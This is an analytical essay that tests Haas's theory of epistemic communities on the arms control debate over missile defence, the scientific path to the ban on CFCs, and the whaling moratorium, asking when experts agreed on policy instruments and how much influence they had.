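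Inspection was also an issue in the test ban. Early in 1963 the Soviet Union was willing to accept three inspections a year, and the United States wanted at least seven. They settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests from a distance, but still allowed underground tests. Teller's contribution to the Daedalus issue tied arms control to a principle of openness between nations. Schelling's reciprocal measures needed much less openness, because a country that can see its rival's behaviour can stop cooperating in response. The dispute was about what makes an agreement safe, so it falls partly under causal beliefs and only partly under policy.

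In 1961 several of Kennedy's advisers, including Wiesner, thought a few hundred land-based missiles were enough. The Air Force wanted thousands, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, settled on 1,000. Stable deterrence requires that some missiles survive a Soviet attack, but how many to build depends on how accurate one expects Soviet missiles to be and how much damage one thinks would deter a Soviet leader. Arms controllers did not agree on how much damage would be enough, which is more a question of psychology than of physics.

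They had no common position on missile defence either when the field began. The *DDRE BMD Assessment*, an April 1961 review by the Pentagon's research office, gave several reasons to keep developing a defence, including that it might be much more effective "in an arms control environment", presumably because limits on offensive missiles would make any attack smaller. Officials could therefore treat arms control as an argument for missile defence in the same year that the movement's main books appeared.

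### The case of Donald Brennan

Brennan pursued this line of thought further than anyone. He edited the 1961 book *Arms control, disarmament, and national security*, based on the Daedalus issue, so he had as good a claim as anybody to belong to the original group. By the end of the decade he was at the Hudson Institute, a research centre that Kahn had helped found, and was one of the most prominent advocates of missile defence.

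Brennan (1969), in *For the ABM*, agreed with his opponent George Rathjens, a chemist and arms control specialist, that the United States should negotiate with the Soviet Union. He wanted both countries to build large defences of their populations instead of adding offensive weapons. He supported Safeguard, the system the Nixon administration proposed that year, but thought it too small and objected that it would protect the missiles that held the other country's people hostage. In a *New York Times* article that year, he also added "mutual" to "assured destruction", McNamara's term for the ability to devastate an attacker, which gave the policy the acronym MAD (*In the Shadow of MAD*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2001).

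Brennan's proposal is coherent on the arms controllers' own terms. If the two countries in the earlier example each cut their missiles from 1,000 to 100 and kept 80 interceptors, only 20 missiles would arrive in a full surprise attack. Neither side could destroy the other, whoever fired first. His critics doubted that anyone could reach this position. A government facing a growing defence would be reluctant to give up offensive missiles, and most of the scientists in the debate thought that an attacker could overwhelm or fool a defence for less than it cost to build. The disagreement was partly technical, about what interceptors could do, and partly about how the Soviet Union would react.

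Brennan's objection was also moral. He thought it wrong, and not merely risky, to base security on the vulnerability of civilians. Other arms controllers disliked the arrangement but accepted it as the safest one available. On the instrument reading, Brennan falls outside the group because he rejected limits on defences. But he may already fall outside it under Haas's first two criteria, because he disagreed with the others over principled beliefs and over what defences would do. He dissented on policy alone only if both disagreements count as differences of emphasis within a shared outlook.

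In March 1972 Boylan, Brennan and Kahn of the Hudson Institute continued the dispute in *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"* and a companion report on alternatives. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty two months later, and Brennan attacked it in print that June.

### From a conference paper to a treaty

The argument against missile defence became prominent in 1964. In January the engineer Jack Ruina, who had just finished running the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. Later that year Wiesner and Herbert York, who had headed the Pentagon research office until 1961, argued in *Scientific American* that neither side could solve its security problem by technical means. Paul Nitze, a senior defence official who had drafted much of the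 Gaither report, called the article "outrageous". In November the Soviet Union paraded what looked like a missile defence system, which Western analysts called Galosh.

McNamara came to share the arms controllers' view. He described an "action-reaction phenomenon" in which each side's weapons provoked the other's, and a "mad momentum" that pushed governments to deploy any weapon that worked. He did not prevail at once, and in 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a thin defence with 15 sites in the continental United States and one each in Hawaii and Alaska. Officials presented it mainly as protection against China.

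In 1969 Nixon replaced the Sentinel missile defense system with Safeguard, which used the same components but placed them chiefly around Minuteman missile silos. His administration could then defend the system in the arms controllers' own terms, as a way to protect the American ability to retaliate. Wohlstetter, whose work on vulnerable bombers had helped start the field, supported it for that reason. Many scientists testified against it in Congress. The political scientist Michael Brenner, whom Adler quotes, credits them with separating the questions that science could settle from those that required subjective judgement. The Senate very narrowly let Safeguard proceed that August.

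Soviet experts took longer to persuade. Western delegates to a 1958 Geneva conference on surprise attack often said that logical argument should be enough to convince the Eastern side, but it was not. In the early 1960s, RAND analysts noted that Soviet military planners seemed uninterested in the technical approach to arms control. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still maintained that defensive weapons saved lives and did not cause the arms race.

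Meanwhile, small groups of American and Soviet scientists kept meeting. A joint study group organised by the Harvard chemist Paul Doty began in 1965 and met for ten years, alongside Pugwash and the Dartmouth conferences, which were unofficial Soviet-American meetings dating from 1959. Adler regards such contacts as one way an idea that Americans had developed at home reached the Soviet leadership, and he contrasts this with studies of communities that were international from the start.

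The treaty that Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972 barred both countries from building a defence of their whole territory. Each could defend only its capital and one field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each site.

### Whether agreement came before influence

The arms controllers became influential before they agreed on limiting missile defences, so that agreement does not explain how they became influential. By 1961 members of the group were advising the president, and Congress had created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which gave their subject a permanent office in government. The group then had an approach and several proposals, but no common position on missile defence. The serious case against missile defence appeared in 1964, after several of the people who made that case had served in government or worked closely with it, and most of the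 public argument came in 1969.

Schelling told Congress that year that "we think differently now", partly because technology had forced the change and partly because of a decade of hearings, budget justifications and negotiations with allies and enemies. Over that decade, he said, the vulnerability of retaliatory weapons had become the main criterion for choosing American weapons and for designing agreements with the Soviet Union. Schelling had taken part in this work and had reason to think well of it, but his account fits the dates and suggests that agreement on particular measures grew as the experts advised governments.

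By 1969 there was wide agreement against missile defence. Kahn, who supported it, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who spoke in public or consulted part-time on defence opposed it. He had an interest in presenting the debate as unfair, so the figure may be too high, but it is unlikely to be wildly wrong. *ABM Again*, a Harvard Crimson review of a book-length debate in which Wiesner argued against the system and Brennan for it, also described the country's best minds as almost unanimous.

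Some of this unanimity was recent and may have been shallow. Wildavsky (1969), in *The Politics of ABM*, observed that supporters of missile defence, who used to believe in nuclear deterrence, now led the challenge to it, while opponents on the left who had been sceptical of deterrence had become firmly attached to it. Wildavsky was writing about the wider political fight as much as about experts. But if he was right, many people who opposed Safeguard had adopted the theory of stable deterrence because it supported a conclusion they had already reached. They would have agreed on the instrument before they agreed on causes, the reverse of the order in Haas's account.

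It is also uncertain how far this agreement produced the treaty. The Stimson Center, an American research institute that works on arms control and is therefore a sympathetic source, credits the arms control community with persuading enough citizens and members of Congress that missile defence was not worth the effort. Adler himself lists other Soviet motives for a treaty, including fear of the American technological lead, the arrival of missiles with several independently aimed warheads, a wish to put parity with the United States in writing, and a hope of saving money. A government with those motives might have accepted limits on defences without believing the theory behind them. Historians have also questioned how far American policy followed the theory. Mahnken, in *Book Review Roundtable*, describes Brendan Green's *The Revolution That Failed* as a challenge to the idea that Cold War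 theories of mutual destruction explain the nuclear competition.

These doubts are about how much influence the group had, and they do not change the dates. Anything the arms controllers achieved in Kennedy's first years came without agreement among them on missile defence.

### Common ground against rivals

Adler implies that common ground against rivals is enough for coherence, since he calls the factions a single community and gives it a key role in the creation of arms control. But people with no common goal can oppose the same rivals. Schelling and a disarmer could both oppose a campaign for superiority, Schelling because it made deterrence unstable and the disarmer because it kept the weapons in existence. Such an alliance is a coalition, which Haas's definition is meant to exclude.

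Adler doesn't count every opponent of nuclear superiority as a member. The Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), the best-known organisation of the American peace movement, sometimes supported arms control, but Adler places the peace movement outside the community because its vision of peace was radically different. Membership as he applies it therefore requires some shared positive belief. The natural candidate is that insecure weapons tempt governments to strike first and that enemies can reduce the temptation by agreement. The factions accepted this as a reason for action, though disarmers regarded it as provisional.

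Another way to tell an enterprise from a coalition is to see what its members do when a rival weakens. A coalition united only by opposition to that rival should break up. General disarmament lost most of its standing in American debate during the 1960s, yet the arms controllers came to agree more on missile defence, with exceptions such as Brennan. This favours Adler, though advocates of superiority were still active and the fight over Safeguard gave the arms controllers a new opponent.

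Adler's account is weaker in how it defines a rival. If researchers count Brennan as a member in 1961 and a rival in 1969, they drop members who come to disagree, so those who remain will always have common ground against their rivals. A fair count follows everyone who held the founding beliefs at the start.

### The arms controllers on the four levels

The factions and almost everyone they argued with wanted to avoid nuclear war. The factions also agreed to pursue arms limits by agreement with the Soviet Union and to judge each limit by whether it made a first strike less tempting. Who counts as a member depends on how this shared direction is worded. Brennan favoured negotiated limits, so he shared the direction in its general form, but by 1969 he had rejected the narrower version, which was to stabilise deterrence by leaving both populations exposed. The general form describes the group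 of 1961 better, since the assessment from the Pentagon's research office shows that defence and arms control still seemed compatible then.

The group did not agree on an instrument when it first gained influence. By 1969 most members agreed on limiting missile defences, but they agreed much less on a complete test ban or on how many missiles were enough. An instrument reading therefore implies that the arms controllers became an epistemic community several years after they had entered the White House and helped to change how the government thought about nuclear war. Haas's summary of the case fits the looser reading, because he credits them with framing the issue for debate and thereby bringing about the outcomes they preferred.

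Even the people who wrote the ABM Treaty did not fully agree. Nitze lobbied for the Safeguard missile defence system in 1969, then served on the delegation that negotiated the limits. The two positions were compatible because a government that is building a defence can offer to limit it in return for concessions.

The negotiators chose the settings. The allowance of two sites each reflected what the countries had started to build, since the Soviet Union was defending Moscow and the United States its missile silos. In 1974 the two governments cut the allowance to one site each. The theory of stable deterrence does not favour 100 interceptors over 150. It requires only that the defence be too small to stop the missiles that would survive a first strike, and both numbers met that condition against a rival with more than a thousand missiles, many of them in submarines.

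## Ozone scientists and the ban on CFCs

Writers on expert influence often cite the ozone layer as a case in which experts united behind a particular measure, a ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Haas named ozone as one of two cases in which an epistemic community identified specific policies for states to adopt. CFCs are industrial chemicals that destroy ozone, a gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed to the ban in 1990, sixteen years after two chemists first warned about CFCs. For most of those years the experts did not agree on a ban, much as the arms controllers took years to agree on limiting missile defences.

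### A hypothesis and a ban on spray cans

Manufacturers valued CFCs because they were non-toxic, did not burn and seemed to react with nothing. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that this stability made CFCs a threat to the ozone layer. A CFC molecule lasts long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks it apart and frees a chlorine atom. The chlorine destroys ozone in a chain reaction that leaves the chlorine free to react again, so a single atom can destroy as many as 100,000 ozone molecules. That autumn Rowland warned that a tenth of the ozone layer could disappear within 50 years. His warning was based on calculations, and nobody had yet observed any loss.

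Rowland also pressed governments to act, but accounts differ on what he asked for. The Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning* reports that he repeatedly urged a ban on CFCs for more than a decade. According to Grundmann's *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (2002), he first demanded a ban on CFCs in spray cans, and called for a general ban only after scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. If Grundmann is right, even the most outspoken scientist did not call for the measure eventually adopted until more than ten years into the dispute.

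Few colleagues followed Rowland. Many considered him an extremist, and almost no university chemistry department invited him to speak for nearly a decade, according to the New Statesman (2012). James Lovelock, the British scientist whose equipment had detected CFCs in the atmosphere, thought Rowland was going too far and called for a "bit of British caution". Lovelock had assumed that CFCs were harmless, so their disagreement began over whether CFCs caused harm.

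American officials acted before most scientists were willing to. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence strongly supported the hypothesis that CFCs deplete the ozone layer, and in 1978 two federal agencies banned CFCs in nearly all aerosol sprays, which had used 55 per cent of American CFC production. World production fell briefly, then rose again because manufacturers were using more CFCs in air conditioners, insulation and other products. Grundmann points out that governments based these first measures on disputed model calculations.

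### The Vienna Convention

The European Community adopted decisions on CFCs in 1980 and 1982. By the time 36 states met in Vienna in March 1985, they were split over how to control them. A group that included the United States wanted to ban CFCs in most aerosols everywhere, as it had done at home. The Community preferred to cap production capacity.

UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1985) settled little. Its general obligations commit states to protect health and the environment from changes in the ozone layer, but do not name CFCs. States must adopt policies to control activities "should it be found" that these have or are likely to have adverse effects. A separate resolution recognises both the "possibility" that CFCs can significantly deplete ozone and the need to assess this further.

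The resolution also notes that a working group of legal and technical experts had been unable to finish a protocol on CFCs. It asks UNEP's director to convene a group to continue the work and authorises him to call a diplomatic conference, if possible in 1987. It also asks interested parties to sponsor a workshop, under UNEP's patronage, on the costs and effects of different controls. Meanwhile, it asks states to limit their emissions "by any means at their disposal", by controlling either production or use. The governments had therefore agreed on a goal and, more tentatively, on negotiating international controls to reach it. A treaty is weak evidence of what scientists believed, but the experts in the working group had evidently not agreed on an instrument that their governments would accept.

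### From the ozone hole to a 50 per cent cut

Two months after the Vienna meeting, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported large losses of ozone over Antarctica. Scientists disagreed about the cause. One theory attributed the losses to weather and winds, which Rowland called "the tooth fairy theory". According to Grundmann, there was still no commonly accepted explanation when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

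Meanwhile, Robert Watson of NASA was trying to produce a single account of the science. Six reports on the state of knowledge were circulating in the early 1980s, and Watson told Grundmann that industry was looking at their differences rather than their common ground. He led an international assessment that appeared in 1986. That November, the US State Department issued its principles for a protocol, proposing a freeze on CFCs, then scheduled reductions of up to 95 per cent, with periodic reviews of the science.

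The schedule of cuts in CFC production and consumption was a new instrument. It covered every use and left industry to decide which to give up first, whereas an aerosol ban covers only one. American officials now wanted more than the aerosol ban they had adopted in 1978 and promoted abroad as recently as 1985.

Other governments were far from accepting their figures. In February 1987 Winfried Lang, the Austrian diplomat who chaired the negotiations, said that a cut of no more than 10 to 20 per cent was feasible over the next decade. In April UNEP convened scientists to compare what their models predicted under different control strategies. The European Community's position depended partly on whose turn it was to chair its environment ministers. According to Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), a committee of the past, present and future chairs drafted the position, and it could support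 stricter controls once Britain was no longer among the three.

The Montreal Protocol committed governments to cut CFC consumption by 50 per cent by the end of the century. The figure lay between the American and European positions, and no scientific model supported it over others. Parson (1997), in *International Environmental Negotiations*, a review of three books, summarises an explanation by Patrick Szell, who took part in the talks for Britain. Advocates of controls could open with extreme demands and still gain a great deal after compromising, while their opponents could not ask for less than the status quo. Advocates also pushed for quick decisions when public concern was high.

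### From a cut to a ban

Some scientists wanted deeper cuts almost at once. In October 1987 the Harvard physicist Michael McElroy told Congress that "immediate additional cuts" were needed. In March 1988 a panel led by Watson reported that ozone above the United States had fallen by 2.3 per cent between 1969 and 1987, and by up to 6.2 per cent in winter. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, then promised for the first time to stop making CFCs. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) called for a total ban that September. Twelve European governments followed in March 1989, and 93 countries agreed to a ban in June 1990. Industrialised countries phased out CFCs in 1996, and developing countries had ten more years.

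The chemistry explains why a 50 per cent cut could not last long. In an invented example, the world releases 100 units of a CFC a year and natural processes destroy 15, so the amount in the air grows by 85 units a year. Halving emissions only slows the growth to 35 units. Emissions would have to fall by 85 per cent for the amount to level off, and by more for it to decline. Anyone who accepts this and wants less chlorine in the stratosphere will favour something close to a ban, whereas the arms controllers' theory of deterrence never led so directly to a specific target.

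All the participants professed the goal of protecting the ozone layer throughout, so the table below leaves it out.

| Date | Direction | Instrument | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–77 | Scientists dispute whether to act before anyone observes damage | Rowland backs a ban, at least on spray cans | None |
| 1978 | American officials act; other governments are undecided | Aerosol ban, in the United States | Nearly all sprays |
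| March 1985 | Governments agree to negotiate controls | Disputed | None |
| September 1987 | Governments agree to reduce CFCs | Scheduled cuts covering all uses | 50 per cent, which some scientists think too little |
| 1988–90 | Eliminate CFCs | Ban | End dates, which governments later bring forward |

### Haas's account

Haas attributes the CFC regulations largely to a transnational epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers. Its members gathered information, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. They persuaded individuals and in some cases took over decision-making channels. In Haas's view, their most important achievement was to influence the United States and DuPont, and so change the situation that other governments and firms faced.

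UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists the people Haas counted as members, 14 by name plus unnamed EPA officials. Nine of the 14 were researchers, among them Rowland, Molina, McElroy, Watson and Farman. The other five were officials. Mostafa Tolba, a microbiologist, directed UNEP, and Peter Usher, a meteorologist, worked on its atmosphere programme. Lee Thomas ran the EPA, and John Negroponte and Richard Benedick handled the issue at the State Department. Ten of the 14 worked in the United States, which makes the community less transnational than Haas's description suggests.

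This membership may make it too easy to show that the community influenced American policy. Benedick led the American negotiators and Thomas ran the agency that regulated CFCs, so if both were members, it is hardly surprising that the American position reflected the community's views. It would be more informative to ask how the two of them came to hold those views, and whether scientists persuaded them. It is also unclear whether Negroponte, a diplomat, was a recognised expert in the field, as Haas's definition requires.

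The case for influence through UNEP is similar. Tolba used his office to press for controls and to bring modellers and negotiators together. But Parson reports that Szell attributes Tolba's power partly to luck. Tolba became a strong mediator when two factions were deadlocked and the chair suddenly had to leave a meeting, and he kept the role for several years.

Haas based the article on more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, and on UNEP and State Department files. He did the interviews between 1988 and 1990, after governments had signed the protocol and while they were moving to a ban, so people on the winning side might well have remembered agreeing earlier than they did. The files are better evidence for the years before 1987. One interview does point to shared values. In April 1988 a scientist at a non-governmental organisation described opponents as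 "Martians" with a "different standard of values".

The article defines an epistemic community, in a passage Grundmann quotes, as one whose members "pursue common policy goals", whereas Haas's introduction to the same issue of the journal uses the phrase "common policy enterprise". "Goals" suggests agreement on ends or a general approach, and Haas's summary describes the community as pushing for regulation of CFC use, which is a general direction. He treats the strictness of the regulations as something members helped bring about.

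### Litfin's knowledge brokers

Karen Litfin, an American political scientist, tested Haas's theory on the same case. In the simple version of the theory, scientists reach a consensus, form a community and then promote cooperation between governments. According to Parson, Litfin (1994) found in *Ozone discourses* that her evidence did not support this version. Scientists did not fully agree, and the science alone could not determine policy. Policy conclusions also depended on assumptions about matters such as how fast CFC use would grow, so the same findings supported different interpretations, which served different interests.

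Haas's own notes contain an example of what she meant. Models of the period projected ozone levels over a century, and their results depended heavily on how fast CFC emissions were assumed to grow. The predicted effects on public health were 90 per cent greater with annual growth of 2.5 per cent than with 1.2 per cent. Two scientists who agreed on every chemical reaction could still disagree about how urgent the problem was if they expected different sales of refrigerators and air conditioners.

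Litfin emphasises a change of framing in 1986, when attention turned to what would happen if CFC production kept growing for decades. She also argues that the ozone hole made some interpretations more acceptable than others, even though negotiators claimed not to be considering it. After 1987, policies came to be judged by how much chlorine they would put into the stratosphere, which was easier to agree on than the resulting loss of ozone. "Knowledge brokers", technically trained officials at fairly low levels of government, did most of this interpreting.

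Haas thanks Litfin for comments on earlier versions of his article, but he does not seem to have published a direct reply to her book. Their accounts overlap, since Haas's community was never limited to scientists and his list includes EPA officials of the kind she describes. They disagree mainly about whether the officials passed on what scientists had agreed or gave it a meaning that the science did not have. For the years before 1986, the evidence favours Litfin. Rowland's isolation, the six competing reports and the wording of the Vienna resolution are hard to reconcile with a united community guiding governments. Grundmann goes further and argues that "strictly speaking" there was no epistemic community before the joint assessments.

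Haas's account fits the later years better. The 1988 findings on ozone loss came from a joint assessment, and DuPont changed its position within weeks. The ban followed the science more closely than the 50 per cent cut had.

Neither account rules out other causes. According to Parson, Litfin acknowledges that her approach cannot test rival hypotheses. Falkner emphasises the power of the companies that controlled the technology, since the problem lent itself to a technological solution (*The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, 2005). Senators had also introduced bills to control CFCs, and Benedick told Congress that these had helped him negotiate a strong treaty. Grundmann gives most weight to public concern, which outspoken scientists helped to create. Pielke objects that newspapers hardly covered ozone between 1977 and 1985, when governments developed much of the policy framework (*Technological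 Chicken and Regulatory Egg*). Both could be right, because Grundmann's evidence of intense publicity comes mainly from the months before Montreal.

### Was there a community before the ban?

The instrument reading requires experts to agree on a policy instrument, so when the ozone group became an epistemic community depends on how that instrument is described. If it was a schedule of cuts in CFCs, American officials had agreed on it by November 1986, since cuts of 50 and 100 per cent are different levels of the same instrument. If it was a ban, broad agreement came only in 1988, after the Montreal Protocol.

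Both dates are a problem for Haas's explanation. He credits the community above all with changing American policy, and the United States had adopted its position by November 1986. A group that formed when it agreed on that position cannot have caused the United States to adopt it. A defender of the instrument reading could correctly reply that a community formed in 1986 still had ten months to influence Montreal and several years to influence the ban, but this does not explain the American decision.

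The instrument reading is also hard to apply to members who changed their minds. Some of them backed an aerosol ban in the 1970s, scheduled cuts in 1986 and a full ban in 1988. If a community requires agreement on an instrument, then either this one dissolved and re-formed each time or there were three communities with much the same members. It is simpler to describe one group that kept the aim of cutting CFC emissions without waiting for proof of damage, and replaced its instruments as evidence came in. By the late 1980s, for example, aerosols accounted for only 4 per cent of CFC use in the United States, so a ban on sprays could do little more there.

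Even if experts need only share a policy direction, the community does not extend back to 1974. Rowland and Molina favoured early action, but there is little sign that most of the other researchers on Haas's list did so publicly in the 1970s. As late as March 1988, a DuPont spokesman suggested Watson for a television panel as a "true, objective scientist", in place of Rowland or an environmentalist. Watson may have agreed with Rowland but said less. There is reasonable evidence that most members shared a direction only from 1986, about a year before governments accepted any cut and about two years before the EPA called for a ban.

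Requiring experts to agree on the direction of policy adds more here than it did in the Mediterranean, where that agreement followed closely from the ecologists' model. A chemist could accept that chlorine destroys ozone and still want to wait until someone measured the loss before restricting CFCs. Scientists did not establish that ozone was declining worldwide until 1988, and by then the CFCs that would reach the stratosphere over the following decades were already in the air. Whether to wait depended partly on the chemistry and partly on how much risk to accept, so some of the scientists who disagreed with Rowland may have differed from him in their principled beliefs as well as in the policy they favoured.

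## Whale biologists and the moratorium

Whaling is the other case in which Haas saw a community identify specific policies for states to adopt. The best-known policy, the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling, came from campaigners, and the whale biologists who made up the expert community disagreed about it. Haas drew on M. J. Peterson's *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling* (1992), which describes how an epistemic community of whale biologists (cetologists), an interest group of whaling industry managers and a lobbying coalition of environmentalists competed to influence governments. In Peterson's account, the biologists shaped particular decisions only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The managers had more influence before then and the environmentalists had more afterwards, but the biologists always had enough to rule out the most extreme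 options on either side.

### How whales became stocks to manage

Governments set up the International Whaling Commission (IWC) under a 1946 treaty that was meant to conserve whales so that the whaling industry could develop in an orderly way. They limited the Antarctic catch to 16,000 "blue whale units" a season. One blue whale counted as a unit, as did two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales (Gambell 1993, *International Management of Whales and Whaling*). The industry had used a similar unit to control its output of oil. A limit of this kind gives no extra protection to the scarcest species. Three scientists proposed the figure of 16,000, and one of them recalled that the other two preferred it to 15,000 or 20,000 because it "looked more reliable" (Andresen 1993, *The Effectiveness of the International Whaling Commission*).

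Peterson quotes the fisheries scientist John Gulland, who recalled that almost nobody was doing quantitative studies of whale stocks in 1955. Most of the scientists whom member governments appointed to the commission's Scientific Committee thought the catch limit was too high but found it hard to say by how much.

In 1961 the commission asked three specialists in population dynamics, Douglas Chapman, K. R. Allen and Sidney Holt, to analyse the stocks independently. Gulland joined them later. None of them came from a country with a whaling fleet in the Antarctic. They used methods recently developed for fisheries to estimate how large each stock was and how many whales the fleets could catch each year without shrinking it. In 1963 the commission protected humpbacks south of the equator and blue whales in most of the far south. In 1965 it agreed to bring the total Antarctic catch below the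 sustainable yield within three years, and it first set such a limit in 1967. The biologists probably deserve some credit for this, but Andresen points out that by then the fleets could not find enough whales to fill their quotas, so they had less to lose from lower limits.

These specialists and the biologists who adopted their methods shared the causal theory that each stock grows at a rate that depends on its size and declines when whalers take more than it can replace. They also shared the aim of keeping stocks large enough to hunt indefinitely, and they judged claims about whales by catch records, biological data and population models.

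### A sustainable catch in numbers

Hunting can make a whale stock more productive because the survivors find more food, mature younger and become pregnant more often. Suppose a stock numbered 10,000 before whaling began, and its growth rate falls steadily from 8 per cent a year when whales are very scarce to zero at 10,000. The surplus of births over natural deaths is the number of whales multiplied by the growth rate.

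| Whales alive | Growth rate without hunting | Surplus each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0% | 0 |
| 7,500 | 2% | 150 |
| 5,000 | 4% | 200 |
| 2,500 | 6% | 150 |

If whalers take exactly the surplus, the stock stays the same size. The largest surplus, 200 whales from a stock of 5,000, is the maximum sustainable yield. A catch of 150 can be sustainable for a stock of either 7,500 or 2,500, so a steady catch does not show that a stock is healthy.

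In 1974 the commission based a rule on this theory, partly in response to calls for a moratorium. Whalers could take at most 90 per cent of the maximum sustainable yield. The limit fell once the stock dropped below the level that produces that yield, and was zero for any stock more than 10 per cent below that level. In the example, whalers could take 180 whales a year from a stock of 5,000 and none from a stock of 4,400.

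### What the biologists disputed

To apply the rule, biologists had to estimate how many whales were alive, how many there had been before whaling and how fast the stock could grow. Suppose two biologists agree that 5,000 whales are alive, but the second thinks there were originally 12,000. On the second biologist's estimate, the best stock level is 6,000 and whaling must stop if the stock is below 5,400. The second would so advise a catch of zero, while the first would advise a catch of 180, although they accept the same theory and rule.

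Gambell, who was the commission's secretary, reports that estimates changed every year and that catch limits swung widely as a result. By the early 1980s the Scientific Committee found it almost impossible to agree on advice for any stock that whalers were still hunting commercially. Congressional staff attended the 1982 meeting, and their report in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982) shows how far the advice varied.

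| Stock | Scientific Committee's advice for 1983 | What governments decided |
|---|---|---|
| Peruvian Bryde's whales | Majority: none; minority: 340 | 165 |
| Fin whales off Iceland and East Greenland | 118, 167 or 225 | 167 |
| Fin whales off Spain, Portugal and Britain | 78 to 103 | 260 over three years, and at most 120 in any year |
| Western North Pacific sperm whales | No recommendation | 850 over two years |
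| North-east Atlantic minke whales | 1,690 | No limit, but Norway promised to follow the advice |

In the Peruvian case, the majority found errors in the data and concluded that earlier estimates of the stock were between two and six times too high. Agreed advice could also change quickly. In 1983 the commission cut Norway's minke quota from 1,690 to 635 on the committee's advice, according to a press report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past.

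The biologists also disagreed about whether so much uncertainty justified stopping all commercial whaling. The population model gives one reason for a halt. If the stock in the example has 3,000 whales when everyone believes it has 5,000, its surplus is 168, so a catch of 180 reduces it by 12 in the first year and by more each year after that. A stock that had fallen to 2,500 would need about 14 years without hunting to recover to 5,000. Holt, one of the original three specialists, argued that only a halt would allow the commission to get down to "real science", including the study of how whales live together.

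One argument against a general halt is that it also applies to stocks so large that a sizeable error would do little harm. The 1974 rule already banned hunting depleted stocks. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which Holt had represented among the three specialists, told the commission in 1982 that there seemed to be no scientific justification for a global moratorium. It thought that carefully monitored hunting was the best way to find out what a stock could yield, and that moral or aesthetic objections to whaling seemed to lie outside the commission's remit.

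Andresen reports that scientists from non-whaling countries generally supported the moratorium and that those from the main whaling countries opposed it. Andresen is Norwegian, thinks the moratorium was mainly political, and acknowledges a danger of bias. Even so, the split along national lines suggests that many scientists on both sides were interpreting the same uncertain evidence in the way that suited their governments.

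### The vote in Brighton

In 1972, the United Nations conference on the environment in Stockholm called for a ten-year moratorium, and the United States took up the proposal in the commission. Changing the whaling regulations required three quarters of the votes cast. While the commission had around 20 members, the whaling countries and their allies could block changes. But any state could join, and 18 did between 1980 and 1982, most of them sympathetic to the conservationists.

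When the commission met in Brighton in July 1982, five governments had tabled proposals to end or suspend commercial whaling. Supporters of a halt united behind the Seychelles' proposal, which set a catch limit of zero for every stock from the 1985–86 season and required the commission to assess the effects by 1990 and consider setting other limits. To win over governments that feared the whaling countries would leave, the conservationists agreed to abstain when the commission voted on catches for the years before the halt. Delegates had earlier recommended a catch of 2,467 minke whales in the southern hemisphere, but the final figure was 7,072. Many of the governments that wanted a halt because the science was uncertain also let Peru take 165 whales from a stock that most of the Scientific Committee wanted to leave alone.

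The proposal passed by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions, and two more votes against would have defeated it. Japan, the Soviet Union, Norway, Iceland, Peru, Brazil and South Korea voted against it. Switzerland abstained, partly because it doubted that the proposal met the treaty's requirement to base regulations on scientific findings.

The Scientific Committee had not recommended a moratorium. Japan's commissioner said that no scientist had recommended one that year and that the committee's report contained no such advice, and Norway's commissioner made the same complaint. Both had an interest in saying so, but the congressional staff, who celebrated the vote as a historic victory, do not cite any such recommendation either. They credit the new members, the conservationists' common strategy and the poor state of the science, which persuaded some undecided governments to err on the side of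 caution. Gambell also thinks the committee's inability to agree was an important factor in the decision. The biologists therefore affected the vote largely by failing to agree, much as Haas predicts for experts who split into factions.

### Experts and campaigners

Supporters of the moratorium agreed on an instrument and even on its setting, a catch of zero. If agreement on a particular measure defined an epistemic community, they would have a better claim to be one than the biologists. Haas excludes them because of their beliefs. In his diagram of different kinds of group, interest groups and social movements share principled beliefs but not causal ones.

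Government delegates in Brighton gave different reasons for supporting the moratorium. The Seychelles complained that some countries had withheld or falsified data, Antigua called the humane aspect "the overriding concern", and St Lucia compared killing sperm whales to melting down Rodin's statues to make plates. Campaigners outside the hall also had various reasons. Someone who thinks whales are close to extinction and someone who thinks harpooning them is cruel can both support a catch limit of zero without agreeing about whale numbers.

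The distinction is less clear in practice, because campaigners also used the biologists' work. *A Ray of Hope* (1980), a piece in ECO, the newsletter that campaigners produced at the commission's meetings, reported that the Scientific Committee had reached consensus on only three of the six Antarctic areas. In it, campaigners also calculated that low limits in three areas could cut the minke quota by 2,731. This shows that they understood the science, but not that their policy depended on it.

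Haas's test for dependence is whether people withdraw from the debate when the evidence undermines their causal beliefs. Some governments had tied their support for a halt to whaling to the science. Morishita (2013), in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium*, cites a Swedish statement from 1979 that whaling could reopen after a moratorium "based on scientific results", and a British one from 1981 that a permanent ban was not intended. According to Andresen, by the early 1990s there was no scientific doubt that some species were abundant enough to hunt, yet most of the commission's members still refused to allow hunting. Morishita is a Japanese fisheries scientist who defends whaling, and he and Andresen are both from whaling countries, but the refusal is not in dispute.

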